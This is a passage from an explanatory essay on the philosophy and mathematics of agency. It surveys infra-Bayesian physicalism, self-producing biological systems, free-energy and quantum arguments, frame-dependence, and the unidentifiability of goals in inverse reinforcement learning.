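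Kosoy and Appel therefore replace a single probability distribution with a set of them. An agent that has no idea what a program will return accepts every distribution over 0 and 1, and changing the outputs never produces a distribution outside the set. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. To choose a policy, the agent compares each policy's worst expected result across the set. The method also suits an agent that cannot hold a full model of its world, because a set of distributions can describe some features of the world precisely and leave the rest open.

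It also partly solves the problem of how to suppose that a fixed program returns something other than what it does. The agent starts with Knightian uncertainty about its own output. To consider an option, it keeps only the distributions under which its program returns that option, and it never has to reason from a contradiction.

Kosoy and Appel's agent treats a run of its program as its own choice only if the run continues an unbroken history of earlier runs. Someone might run the program with false memories, and an agent that treated such runs as its own choices could never trust its memory enough to learn. Dai's theory does not have this restriction.

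### From a running program to a goal

The bridge transform identifies running programs, but most of them are not agents. To measure how well a program serves a given utility function, Kosoy and Appel compare it with policies chosen at random. With logarithms to base 2, the program's score in bits is

*g* = −log<sub>2</sub> *P*(a random policy does at least as well as the program)

Suppose the goal is to leave the maze within four moves, and a random policy picks each move from four directions. Only one of the 256 possible sequences succeeds, so a program that succeeds scores 8 bits. The planner and the wall-following rule both succeed in the original maze. The full definition averages over many hypotheses about the universe, and the planner would score higher than the rule under those that place the exit elsewhere.

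We can also run the comparison in reverse and find a program's goal by looking for a simple utility function on which the program scores well. A program is then an agent to the extent that such a function exists. But several goals can fit one program, just as several can fit one pattern of behaviour. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023* included a conjecture about when behaviour determines a utility function, which turned out to be false as stated because, as a reader suggested, one can change the utility of situations the agent never reaches without changing which policy is best.

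A reader also objected that a later version of the measure may give a low score to a program that explicitly searches for the best action, because such a program can be very short. Kosoy agreed and replied that a realistic version would have to account for computing time as well as length. This weakness is significant because, on the internal view, explicit search is the distinguishing feature of an agent.

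### Programs an agent would rather not run

In Kosoy and Appel's theory, an agent's preferences depend only on which programs run and what they return, so it cannot value a real tree above a perfect simulation of one. A stranger restriction comes from the bridge transform, which can show that a program is running but never that it is not, because a more detailed description of the physical world might always reveal further programs. For all the agent knows, something smaller than any known particle encodes people who are suffering. Since the agent plans for the worst case, in which such a program is running anyway, it gains nothing by preferring that the program not run. Kosoy and Appel therefore adopt a monotonicity principle, under which running more programs can never make things worse.

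An agent that cares only about its own experiences might see a red room, a green room, both or neither. Under the principle, no outcome can be better than seeing both rooms or worse than seeing neither, so the agent cannot dislike the green room enough to prefer seeing only the red one to seeing both. Nothing is worse than death for such an agent, or worse than the destruction of everything for an agent that cares about the whole world. People can easily imagine fates worse than either, which is a strong objection to the theory as an account of human agents. Kosoy and Appel acknowledged the conflict and thought the most likely explanation was that people are not perfect physicalists, but they allowed that something might be wrong with the theory.

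In 2025 Marcus Ogren published a revision, with mathematics by Kosoy, that removes the principle. For a given hypothesis, the original bridge transform keeps every compatible account of which programs are running, including the one in which all of them are. The revised version computes its result from the accounts with the fewest programs running. An agent using it can therefore infer that a program is not running, and can prefer that outcome.

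Kosoy and Appel had originally considered a similar change but expected it to interfere with learning. Making a hypothesis more precise should not introduce possibilities that the vaguer version excluded, but Ogren gives a simple case in which it does. If the hypothesis is that any combination of physics and computations is possible, then under the revised transform the two are unconnected and no program is running. If we narrow the hypothesis to a single physical world and a single output, the program counts as running. It is hard to judge how much this matters because the theory does not yet explain how physicalist agents learn, which Ogren calls the biggest remaining gap.

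## The view that agency needs more than computation

Some philosophers and biologists think that no program is enough by itself to make a system an agent. Their best argument concerns whose goals the system pursues. The maze planner looks for the exit because someone marked the exit on its plan. If it fails, nothing happens to the planner, and the failure matters only to whoever wanted a route. A bacterium dies if it fails to find food, so finding food matters to the bacterium itself, whether or not anyone is watching. On this view, a system has goals of its own only if something is at stake for it in this way.

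### Systems that produce themselves

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde made this idea precise in *Defining Agency* (2009), which sets three conditions for agency:

- Individuality means that the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every agent's boundary depended on an observer, the observer would need another observer to draw its own boundary, and so on without end.
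- Interactional asymmetry means that the system is an active source of what it does.
- Normativity means that the system acts according to norms of its own, by which it can succeed or fail. A planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity.

A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. Parkinson's tremors come from the person's own body, but they follow no norm, so they are not actions. When a cat warms her kitten, the result meets one of the kitten's norms, but the kitten is not acting.

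Asymmetry is the hardest condition to define. It cannot simply mean supplying the energy, because a gliding bird acts while the wind does most of the work. Statistical measures of influence do not capture it either, since someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off move in much the same way afterwards. Barandiaran and colleagues propose that an agent sometimes changes the conditions under which it interacts with its environment. If *S* is the state of the agent and *E* the state of the environment, then

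d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*<sub>*T*</sub>(*S*)

*Q* is the set of conditions that govern the interaction, *p* is the subset the agent can change, and *T* is the limited period in which it changes them. Agent and environment have symmetric roles in the first two equations, and only the third gives the agent a special role. The diver's muscles change *p* by taking the diver off solid ground, after which gravity drives the motion. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that modellers often choose what to treat as a condition and what to treat as an ordinary variable, so the asymmetry may exist only relative to that choice.

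The norms come from the way a living thing maintains itself. A cell is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and makes at least one other possible. Any of them would run down in isolation. The network therefore has a boundary that doesn't depend on an observer, and some conditions are good or bad for it because they help or hinder its survival. An agent is a network of this kind that also adjusts its interaction with the environment in ways that help keep it going. A system that only optimises a function someone else has fixed is not an agent in this sense.

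Living things that regulate their interactions in this way meet the definition, but an agent does not have to be alive. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that the processes might be habits, patterns of brain activity or social practices, as long as they sustain one another. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) traces this kind of organisation from the first self-maintaining cells to human autonomy.

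### Closure to efficient causation

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen had already described self-production mathematically. He borrowed Aristotle's term "efficient cause" for whatever brings about a change, such as a sculptor who carves a statue or an enzyme that speeds up a reaction. A factory's machines are efficient causes of its products but usually come from another factory, whereas a cell makes its own enzymes. A system is closed to efficient causation if it produces all the efficient causes it needs, although it still takes in matter and energy from outside.

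Rosen's basic model has two stages:

*A* —*f*→ *B* —Φ→ *H*(*A*, *B*)

In Rosen's model, metabolism turns raw materials into products. Since metabolism wears out, a repair process uses those products to replace it. The repair process wears out too, and any further process added to replace it would itself need replacing. Rosen ended this regress by letting the products of metabolism also provide the means of replacing the repair process.

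Rosen concluded that no algorithm can capture everything such a system does. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) agree in *Naturalizing relevance realization*. If they are right, living cells are a counterexample to the thesis that a computer could in principle simulate any physical process.

*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) builds on Rosen's idea by assigning a characteristic timescale to each process. Rosen's diagrams leave out time, but a real enzyme eventually decays, and the cell must replace it before its loss does serious damage. Some processes must be faster than those they depend on and others slower. Otherwise, the loop would become a chain that something outside the system had to keep going.

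They use a later version of Rosen's model, by Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr, and add sensing and response to it. By removing parts of the extended model, they separate four properties that other writers often run together:

- Autonomy is the ability of a system to regenerate the structures it depends on.
- Goal-directedness is a tendency towards states in which the system can survive.
- Agency also requires the system to adjust its interaction with the environment by means of anticipation that it generates itself.
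- Open-endedness is the ability to change which variables and actions matter to it in the first place.

A cell-like system without sensing and response could be autonomous without being an agent.

López-Díaz and Gershenson also suggest ways to test for these properties, though they have not yet validated them. One is an index of how far a system makes its own "interpreters", the parts that turn signals into useful responses:

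SCI = Σ *W*<sub>*i*</sub>*c*<sub>*i*</sub> / Σ *W*<sub>*i*</sub>

*W*<sub>*i*</sub> is the importance of interpreter *i* to the system's survival. *c*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if the system maintains that interpreter itself and disabling it disrupts the response, and 0 otherwise. A robot with three equally important controllers that could rebuild only one of them would score a third. To test for anticipation, an experimenter would check whether some internal variable helps predict the system's future survival, and whether disrupting that variable does more harm than equally severe general damage.

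By these standards, a large language model on its own is not an agent, because it does not make or maintain its hardware, power supply or sensors. But closure does not depend on any particular material. López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that a language model could be part of a larger artificial agent that did maintain these parts, so an agent could need more than computation without needing to be alive.

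They criticise Barandiaran and colleagues' definition as too permissive, since flames and thermostats also keep themselves in stable states. This seems unfair for the thermostat, which does nothing to keep itself in existence. A candle flame is a harder case, because its heat melts the wax that feeds it. But the flame does not change how it interacts with its surroundings when the wax runs low, so it too fails the definition.

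### Deciding what is relevant

Jaeger and colleagues also argue that an algorithm operates in what they call a small world, where someone has already specified the possible states and actions. Organisms live in a large world and must work out for themselves what matters. The maze program receives a plan that shows only walls and an exit. Someone lost in a real building might use signs, draughts, the sound of traffic or the direction other people are walking.

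The argument has five steps:

1. Nobody can list in advance all the features of a large world that might be relevant, because they have no property in common and change with the situation.
2. An algorithm needs a defined set of options to search.
3. An algorithm for finding the relevant features would therefore need another algorithm to define its search, which would need another, and so on.
4. Rules of thumb do not end the regress, because a system must recognise what kind of situation it is in before it can choose a suitable rule.
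5. Organisms do pick out relevant features, so they cannot do it entirely by algorithm.

Jaeger and colleagues add that features are relevant only in relation to goals. If nothing is good or bad for a system, nothing can be relevant to it. An organism's most basic goal is to stay alive, whereas a machine has only the purposes people give it. They think organisms work out what is relevant by continually adjusting their goals, their actions and the opportunities they perceive to one another, in ways that no formal model could fully predict. They accept that a program could mimic parts of this process, but not all of it.

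### Behaviour and the ownership of goals

These arguments combine claims about what a system can do with claims about whose goals it pursues, and the two need different kinds of evidence.

| Argument | Premise | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Barandiaran and colleagues | An agent sets its own boundary by producing itself | Whose goals they are |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | An agent changes the conditions of its interaction with the environment | Behaviour |
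| Barandiaran and colleagues | An agent's norms come from what it needs to keep going | Whose goals they are |
| Rosen | A cell produces all the efficient causes it needs | Whose goals they are |
| Rosen | No algorithm can capture everything such a system does | Behaviour |
| Jaeger and colleagues | No algorithm can fully work out what is relevant in a large world | Behaviour |
| Jaeger and colleagues | Nothing is relevant to a system without goals of its own | Whose goals they are |

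The claims about behaviour are the weaker ones. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that researchers can simulate complete, if minimal, precursors of organisms. López-Díaz and Gershenson represent a closed system as a Bayesian network, a graph of variables that affect one another's probabilities. Their mathematics covers changes in the probabilities and in the connections between a fixed set of variables, but not yet the introduction of new variables. This gap does not prove that no algorithm could fill it. Simulation therefore casts doubt on Rosen's claim about algorithms. It does not count against the claim that an agent must actually produce itself, because a simulated cell does not keep the computer running.

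Jaeger and colleagues' own example of a bacterium shows how the regress in the argument from relevance can end. The bacterium swims towards sugar and away from poisons because it inherited responses that worked for its ancestors. It never has to search through every feature of the water, so the regress ends in a mechanism that responds to some features and ignores the rest. Training could end the regress for a program in the same way. The argument also makes an uneven comparison between a physical organism and an abstract algorithm. A robot running a program is in the same large world as the bacterium, and both detect it with a limited set of sensors.

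Jaeger and colleagues called the idea of purely algorithmic systems that think and act like people "a pipe dream". But AI agents now complete long software projects from loosely worded requests, and to do so they must work out which files, tools and error messages matter. This is strong evidence that algorithms can find what is relevant in practice. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that this is only mimicry, but if they would say that of any performance, their claim is no longer about behaviour.

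An AI agent's performance cannot settle whether its goals belong to it. Even an agent as capable as any person would have acquired its goals from training and instructions. But this outside origin cannot disqualify them. If a goal had to originate within the system, bacteria would have none, since natural selection gave them their tendency to seek sugar much as training gives a network its tendencies.

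A better defence is that the bacterium's goal is its own because pursuing it is what currently keeps the bacterium in existence. This distinguishes the bacterium from the maze planner, but it fits people less well. Someone who dies for a cause is surely pursuing a goal of their own. Barandiaran and colleagues can accommodate such cases because they allow habits and social practices to have norms too, but this makes it harder to exclude software. If an AI agent earned the money for its own servers and repairs, its survival would depend on its success, although it would still rely on technicians and chip factories for most of its maintenance. Animals also depend on other organisms for food, so it is unclear how much outside help is too much.

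If an installed goal guides behaviour in the same way as one the system produced itself, we should expect the system to do the same things whether or not the goal is its own. The difference may still matter for other questions, such as whether anything can be good or bad for the system.

Some writers think an agent needs a body but not self-production. In *An Eye for an 'I'*, Miller (2025) argues that agents must be able to sense and manipulate the world they inhabit. On this account, a program can be an agent within a simple game, but its agency is as limited as its world. Miller thinks existing robotics shows how to build artificial agents with bodies, so engineers could meet this requirement.

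### The Watt governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder (1995) challenged computation on grounds unrelated to survival. *What else could it be?* (2010) summarises his contrast between computational and dynamical ways of keeping a steam engine running at a constant speed. A computational device would measure the speed, compare it with the target, calculate how far to move the steam valve, move it, and repeat the process.

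James Watt's centrifugal governor has no such sequence of steps. The engine turns a vertical spindle that carries two hinged arms with a heavy ball on each. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage begins to close the valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. If θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical and ω is the speed of the spindle, then

d²θ/d*t*² = ω² sin θ cos θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r* dθ/d*t*

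where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *l* is the length of the arms and *r* represents friction. The speed influences the angle at every moment, and the angle influences the speed through the valve. The psychologist François Tonneau describes the governor as van Gelder's example of a machine without representations. Van Gelder suggested that cognition resembles such a system more than it resembles a digital computer.

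The claim that the governor lacks representations is doubtful. At a steady speed, cos θ = *g*/(*l*ω²), so arms half a metre long settle at about 60 degrees when the spindle turns 60 times a minute and at about 44 degrees when it turns 50 times a minute. The angle carries information about the speed, and the valve responds to the angle. The philosopher William Bechtel therefore argued that the angle represents the speed. If a computation is any process that transforms inputs into outputs by rule, the governor also computes.

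The governor example shows that a system can regulate something well without symbols, a stored program or a separate planning stage, but it gives no reason to think a program could not do the same job. The governor is not an agent by Barandiaran and colleagues' standard, because an engineer chooses its target speed and someone else replaces its worn parts.

### The free-energy account

The neuroscientist Karl Friston also starts from the fact that organisms persist, but describes it in terms of inference. To survive, an organism must avoid states that would be very unusual for it, such as a fish being out of water. On Friston's account, it does so by minimising a quantity called free energy:

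*F* = *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*q*(*s*) ‖ *p*(*s* | *o*)) − ln *p*(*o*)

Here *o* stands for the organism's observations and *s* for their hidden causes. The first term measures how far the organism's estimate of those causes, *q*, is from the best estimate. The second is the surprise, which is high when the observations are improbable. Since the first term is never negative, free energy is at least as great as the surprise. The organism can reduce free energy by revising its estimate or by acting to change what it observes. The boundary between organism and environment is a Markov blanket, a set of variables whose values, once known, make the inside and outside statistically independent.

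López-Díaz and Gershenson object that such descriptions may fit pendulums, candles and power grids as well as organisms. A Markov blanket is part of a statistical model, whereas a membrane is something a cell has to build and repair. They therefore use these tools only to describe systems they have already identified as self-producing.

The free-energy and organisational accounts both focus on survival, but the free-energy account does not supply what computation lacks according to the organisational account. If the free-energy account is only a way of modelling organisms, it fits the view that agency is a useful description. If organisms literally carry out the inference, as some of its supporters think, it is closer to the view that agency is a kind of internal algorithm. Neither reading supports the claim that agency needs more than computation.

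### Why a purely quantum system could not deliberate

The physical medium may also matter because some media can't do the information processing that agency requires. In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) define an agent as a system that can build a world model, use it to evaluate the likely results of different actions, and reliably carry out the best one. They argue that a purely quantum system can't do these things because it can't copy information freely.

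The obstacle is the no-cloning theorem. A quantum bit can be in the state |0⟩, the state |1⟩ or a combination of the two, called a superposition. Suppose a device copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ correctly onto a blank bit. Quantum processes are linear, so the result for a superposition is the sum of the results for its parts:

(|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 → (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2

Two separate copies of the superposition would instead be in the state (|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩)/2. The device has therefore failed to copy the superposition, and no other device can copy every unknown state either.

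An agent must copy information from its environment to build a world model, and then copy the model to try out each option, such as walking to work or taking the bus. Moving a quantum state into the agent's memory instead of copying it would remove the state from the environment, so the model would describe something no longer there. Approximate copies are of limited help.

With an unlimited supply of perfect copies, the system could simulate every action, but it still could not compare the results and reliably carry out the best one, because quantum processes are linear.

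The argument applies only to systems without decoherence, the process by which interactions, usually with the surroundings, make certain states stable enough to copy. Brains and ordinary computers undergo a lot of decoherence. A quantum computer relies on classical equipment to prepare its inputs, so Adlam and colleagues do not rule out an agent that is partly quantum. Their definition covers only agents that deliberate, so they also set aside thermostats and cells. The medium matters for deliberating agents because deliberation requires copying and comparing information. This limits which physical systems can run the right computation, but it is compatible with the view that agency requires nothing more than running it.

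## Whether there is a fact about which systems are agents

According to Barandiaran and colleagues, a bacterium sets its own boundary, so bacteria were agents long before anyone studied them. If agency is instead a useful description, whether a bacterium is an agent depends on how well describing it as one works compared with describing it in other ways. The two views differ on whether agency is like mass, which an object has by itself, or like velocity, which it has only relative to something else.

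In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, David Abel and colleagues argue that agency is relative to a frame. They start from a version of Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that checking each condition requires a choice that the system itself does not settle, and that these four choices make up the frame.

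### Four choices about a thermostat

Suppose a thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as it cools. When the temperature falls below 20 degrees, the strip closes a switch and the boiler comes on.

An observer has to decide where this system ends. If it consists of the strip and the switch, its output is an electric current. If it includes the boiler and radiators, its output is warm air. If it also includes the person who sets the dial, the target temperature comes from inside the system. Abel and colleagues cite the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or the surroundings, depending on the activity.

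The observer also has to choose which variables might explain why the boiler comes on. If the only variables are the room temperature and the state of the boiler, the thermostat only passes on the effect of the cold, much as a wall falls when a wrecking ball hits it. If the variables include the designers' choices, the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' causal definition. They accept that their results depend on "a choice of variables that appear in our causal model".

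The obvious goal for the thermostat is to keep the hall at 20 degrees, but the goal of closing the switch whenever the strip bends far enough fits its behaviour equally well. Even a broken thermostat that always gives the same output could have the goal of giving that output. To dismiss such goals as trivial, we need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.

Whether the thermostat adapts depends on what counts as a change in behaviour. The switch opens and closes as the hall warms and cools, but the thermostat follows the same rule all year. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so we should ask what it adapts to.

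These examples show that whether a system counts as an agent depends on several choices. Abel and colleagues also claim that the choices are arbitrary, which the examples do not show. We could draw a boundary around the metal strip and the left half of the boiler, but we would learn nothing from it. Abel and colleagues have not yet defined frames mathematically or proved their claim, and they leave open how to choose a frame. The part of their argument about goals has the most mathematical support.

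### Why behaviour does not determine a goal

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell describe the basic difficulty in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Many reward functions may be consistent with a system's policy, even if we know the whole policy and know that it is optimal. A constant reward is always one of them, because if every outcome is worth the same, no action is better than any other and every policy is optimal.

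Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate this problem from two others. The first, which is harmless, is that the same rewards can be written on different scales. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, just as prices in dollars and cents describe the same costs. The second is that an environment may not let the agent reveal what it prefers. If cheese is always on the left, a mouse that goes left may want the cheese or may want to be on the left.

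*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* objects that the constant reward is a misleading example, because some models of choice rule it out. In a maximum-entropy model, like the one behind MEG, an agent with a constant reward takes every action equally often, so a constant reward cannot explain why a mouse keeps going towards the cheese.

Even in these models, however, behaviour in a single environment leaves much undecided. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that we can assign any long-term value *v*(*s*) to each state *s* and still find exactly one reward function that produces both those values and the observed policy π:

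*f*(*s*, *a*) = λ ln π(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ E[*v*(*s*′)]

Here λ represents the randomness of the agent's choices, γ is the weight it gives to the next step relative to the present one, and *s*′ is the next state. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With ten states and four actions, there are 40 rewards to find, but the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. Ten of the rewards therefore remain free.

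The theorem reflects a familiar uncertainty about motives. Someone who goes to the gym every morning may enjoy the exercise, or may dislike it and go for their future health. The two motives can produce the same behaviour as long as exercise improves health, but would produce different behaviour if it stopped doing so. Cao and colleagues therefore argue that we need to know an agent's actual rewards to predict what it will do when its environment changes.

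### Separating goals from mistakes

These results assume that the agent chooses optimally or nearly optimally. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and errors. An observer who knows the policy has to work out both *p* and *R*.

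Suppose a diner can order cake or fruit and always orders cake. Each row of the table explains this behaviour:

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Chooses the lower reward | 0 | 1 | Cake |
| Orders cake whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Cake |

The diner may want cake and choose well, want fruit and get every decision wrong, or have no preference and order cake out of habit.

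Further experiments cannot distinguish the rational cake lover from the irrational fruit lover. If the kitchen starts mixing up the orders, so that anyone who asks for fruit gets cake, the cake lover will ask for fruit. The fruit lover will also ask for fruit, because this planner always picks the option with the worse result. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reverse of a planner, −*p*, as one that treats every reward as its negative. Reversing both the planner and the reward function then leaves the behaviour unchanged:

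(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(−(−*R*)) = *p*(*R*)

The same is true of people who choose imperfectly. In MEG's formula for imperfect optimisers, changing the sign of both β and the utilities leaves every probability unchanged.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes its planner and reward function. A planner that chooses the lowest reward takes about as much code as one that chooses the highest. The explanation with no preference is also among the simplest, because any explanation that predicts the behaviour must contain the information needed to work out the policy, and this one contains almost nothing more. Even if the shortest program for the diner's behaviour searched for ways to get cake, we could call the whole program a habit and set every reward to zero.

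An explanation that people would find reasonable also has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of their preferences would have to include how much of each price was due to this bias. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this information goes beyond what the behaviour contains, but they offer this as a conjecture. Their formal results also assume a "reasonable" programming language, since a sufficiently odd language could make any explanation short.

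The reversed explanation may not be a real alternative. If some state of the diner's brain reliably leads to eating cake, we would normally call it a desire for cake, even if a formula gives it a negative sign. Partial mistakes are a more serious problem. A diner who orders cake every evening and regrets it every morning may want cake, or may want to stop eating it. Someone who wants to help the diner has to decide which. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that this requires normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as rational. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's mistakes.

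### Treating a system as if it were an agent

Even if a system's behaviour fits several goals, we can ask which combinations of beliefs and goals are consistent with that behaviour. Research on "as-if agency" takes this approach without deciding whether the system is truly an agent.

Biehl and Virgo apply it to automata whose internal state changes with each input and determines the next output. An observer interprets such a machine by imagining a decision problem with hidden features, known as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and by assigning beliefs about those features to each internal state. The interpretation is consistent if it meets two conditions:

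- Whenever an input changes the machine's state, the beliefs assigned to the new state are the ones that Bayes' rule derives from the old beliefs and the input.
- In every state, the machine's output is the best action for the imagined problem, given the beliefs assigned to that state.

In their example, the machine's state is a number *m* between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 if *m* is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. If *m* is 0 and the machine receives input 1, *m* becomes 0.25.

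Suppose *m* represents the machine's confidence that a hidden switch is up. In the imagined problem, if the switch is down, output 1 makes it equally likely to be up or down next. Input 1 then has a probability of 0.2 if the switch is up and 0.6 if it is down. By Bayes' rule, the new confidence should be

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25

which is the machine's new state. The other states and inputs match too, and E. J. Sondik showed in 1978 that the best policy for this problem changes output at 0.1188.

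The switch does not have to exist. Biehl and Virgo require beliefs to be consistent but not correct, so connecting the machine to something else would not change the interpretation. The conditions still rule out some interpretations. If input 1 had changed *m* from 0 to 0.3, this one would have failed, although another imagined problem might have fitted. The definition also excludes systems that only approximate Bayes' rule.

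McGregor, timorl and Virgo consider only behaviour, not internal states. They showed that every system can be interpreted as a rational agent, and proved that every deterministic policy is the only optimal policy for some goal in an imagined environment. The environment can make success impossible as soon as the system departs from its actual behaviour. For example, a clock that strikes every hour follows the only optimal policy in a world where one late chime would make success impossible.

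Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices assumes that someone has already specified what belongs in each class. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle. They prove a result that they describe as a kind of "no-go theorem", because it means that agents have no behaviour that sets them apart from everything else.

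The framework also shows that we cannot infer what a system believes from its actions without assuming something about what it wants. Suppose a system enters room X if it succeeds and room Y if it fails. It has a 90 per cent chance of having succeeded, but cannot tell which room it is in. Action A would bring a second success in X, while action B would bring a first success in Y. A system that needs to succeed only once should choose B, because if it is in X it has already succeeded. An observer who didn't know that one success was enough might conclude that the system was sure it was in Y.

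The no-go theorem is less damaging than it sounds. A description of the clock's imagined environment has to list every chime, so it is at least as long as a direct description of the clock's behaviour. Orseau and colleagues' method penalises long goals, so it would favour the direct description. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot rank one interpretation above another, and suspect that limits on memory and computation may provide a way to do so. The theorem shows that consistency with a goal is not enough to distinguish agents. We also need a standard for comparing explanations, and choosing one is part of choosing a frame.

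### Whether looking inside would settle the matter

If a system's behaviour fits too many goals, it seems natural to examine its mechanism. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that defining agency by behaviour is circular, because the same behaviour then both defines agency and serves as evidence for it, even in a system that only imitates an agent.

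Rajcic and Søgaard think that examining a system's internals cannot make goal-directedness objective either. They point out that different mechanisms can realise the same goal, so what an observer learns from one system may not apply to another. They also argue that part of a goal can lie outside the system. A mouse may search for cheese while representing only something yellow, and an astronaut heading for the Evening Star is heading for Venus even if she doesn't know that the two are the same.

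To test whether goals are readable from a network's weights, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two artificial classification tasks. They then trained another classifier to identify each network's task from its raw weights, and it did no better than chance. This is weak evidence for their conclusion. Running a network on examples from both tasks would probably reveal which one it had learned, so the weights contained information that the classifier failed to extract. The networks also sorted points into groups rather than acting on an environment, so they may not have had goals in the relevant sense.

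The argument about the yellow cheese is better. A full record of the mouse's brain might show that the mouse approaches yellow things, but before calling cheese its goal, we would also need to know which things around it are yellow, and perhaps how it learned to approach them. The goal therefore depends on facts outside the mouse. Those facts are the same for everyone, so the argument doesn't show that the goal depends on the observer.

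Rajcic and Søgaard recommend studying how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with several agents, without assuming that each agent has a goal inside it. They still see some use in existing measures, but think researchers should state the assumptions behind them.

### Whether agency is a natural kind

SJ_Beard raised a related doubt in a 2026 forum post, arguing that agency is not a natural kind. A natural kind, as Beard uses the term, is a category that reflects how the world is and not just our interests. Gold is a standard example. "Weed" is not a natural kind, because it covers whatever plants gardeners do not want.

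Beard compares agency to personal identity as the philosopher Derek Parfit understood it. Parfit held that being the same person as before is not a further fact beyond the continuity of one's mind. Similarly, Beard thinks statements about agency summarise other facts, such as how a system processes information, models itself and maintains a boundary. These summaries work well for people but may mislead us about other systems.

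Beard's main worry is that researchers treat a perfect utility maximiser as the true form of an agent, which real agents only approximate. The usual argument for this view is that others can exploit anyone whose preferences do not fit a utility function by leading them through a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Beard replies that someone may have no preference between being a good writer and being a good lawyer without regarding the two as exactly equal. Such a person can avoid exploitation by changing careers only if the new one is definitely better.

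This is a reasonable objection to one model of agents, but most of the views described so far do not require perfect maximisation. A reader of the post also argued that agency is a useful scientific concept, and as much a natural kind as other concepts in biology. Beard accepts that our interests partly determine what counts as a clear boundary. If agency does summarise other facts, we can still investigate each of them. We would only have to stop expecting a single answer to whether a system is an agent when some of those facts count in favour and others count against.

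### What stays the same when the frame changes

A quantity can be relative without being subjective. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour in a train travelling at 100 is moving at 105 kilometres an hour relative to the ground. Both of the passenger's speeds are measurable, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one into the other. Goal-directedness can likewise be measured relative to a specified set of candidate goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives this reply to the claim that goals are mere interpretation, since specifying the candidate goals lets everyone see what the result is relative to. It also notes that a high score shows only that some utility function predicts the behaviour well, not which one belongs to the system.

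The comparison with velocity is imperfect because nobody has a general rule for converting a judgment about agency from one frame to another. But some results do not depend on the frame. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) considers a learning program that shrinks game images before a neural network processes them. The shrinking step may count as part of the agent or part of the environment. The optimal value of a state can depend on this choice, but the program behaves the same either way.

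In Jiang's smallest example, there are two equally likely situations and only one possible action, which earns 1 in one situation and 0 in the other. The learner cannot distinguish them and predicts 0.5 for both. This prediction is correct if the environment hides the difference, because there is then only one situation, but it is wrong in both situations if the agent ignores the difference. A standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 under the first description but only −0.5 under the second, even though the learner earns 0.5 either way. Jiang replaced the theorem's assumptions with ones that do not mention the boundary between agent and environment, and the new version guarantees 0.5 under both descriptions.

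We can also compare frames by how well they help us predict. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's intentional stance could provide such a standard. If we treat a thermostat as having the goal "keep the hall at 20 degrees", we can predict that the boiler will come on when someone opens a window in winter. The goal "do whatever the thermostat does" gives us no predictions until we already know what it does. This standard rules out many silly frames, but it may not select a single best one, because a heating engineer and someone who only wants to stay warm need predictions about different things, and each may do better with a different boundary.

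Interventions rule out more than observation does. The hall and the thermostat's metal strip are usually at the same temperature, so watching the thermostat does not show which of them it regulates. If we hold a candle near the strip on a cold day, the boiler stays off while the hall gets colder. The thermostat therefore responds to the strip's temperature, and keeps the hall warm only because the two temperatures normally agree.

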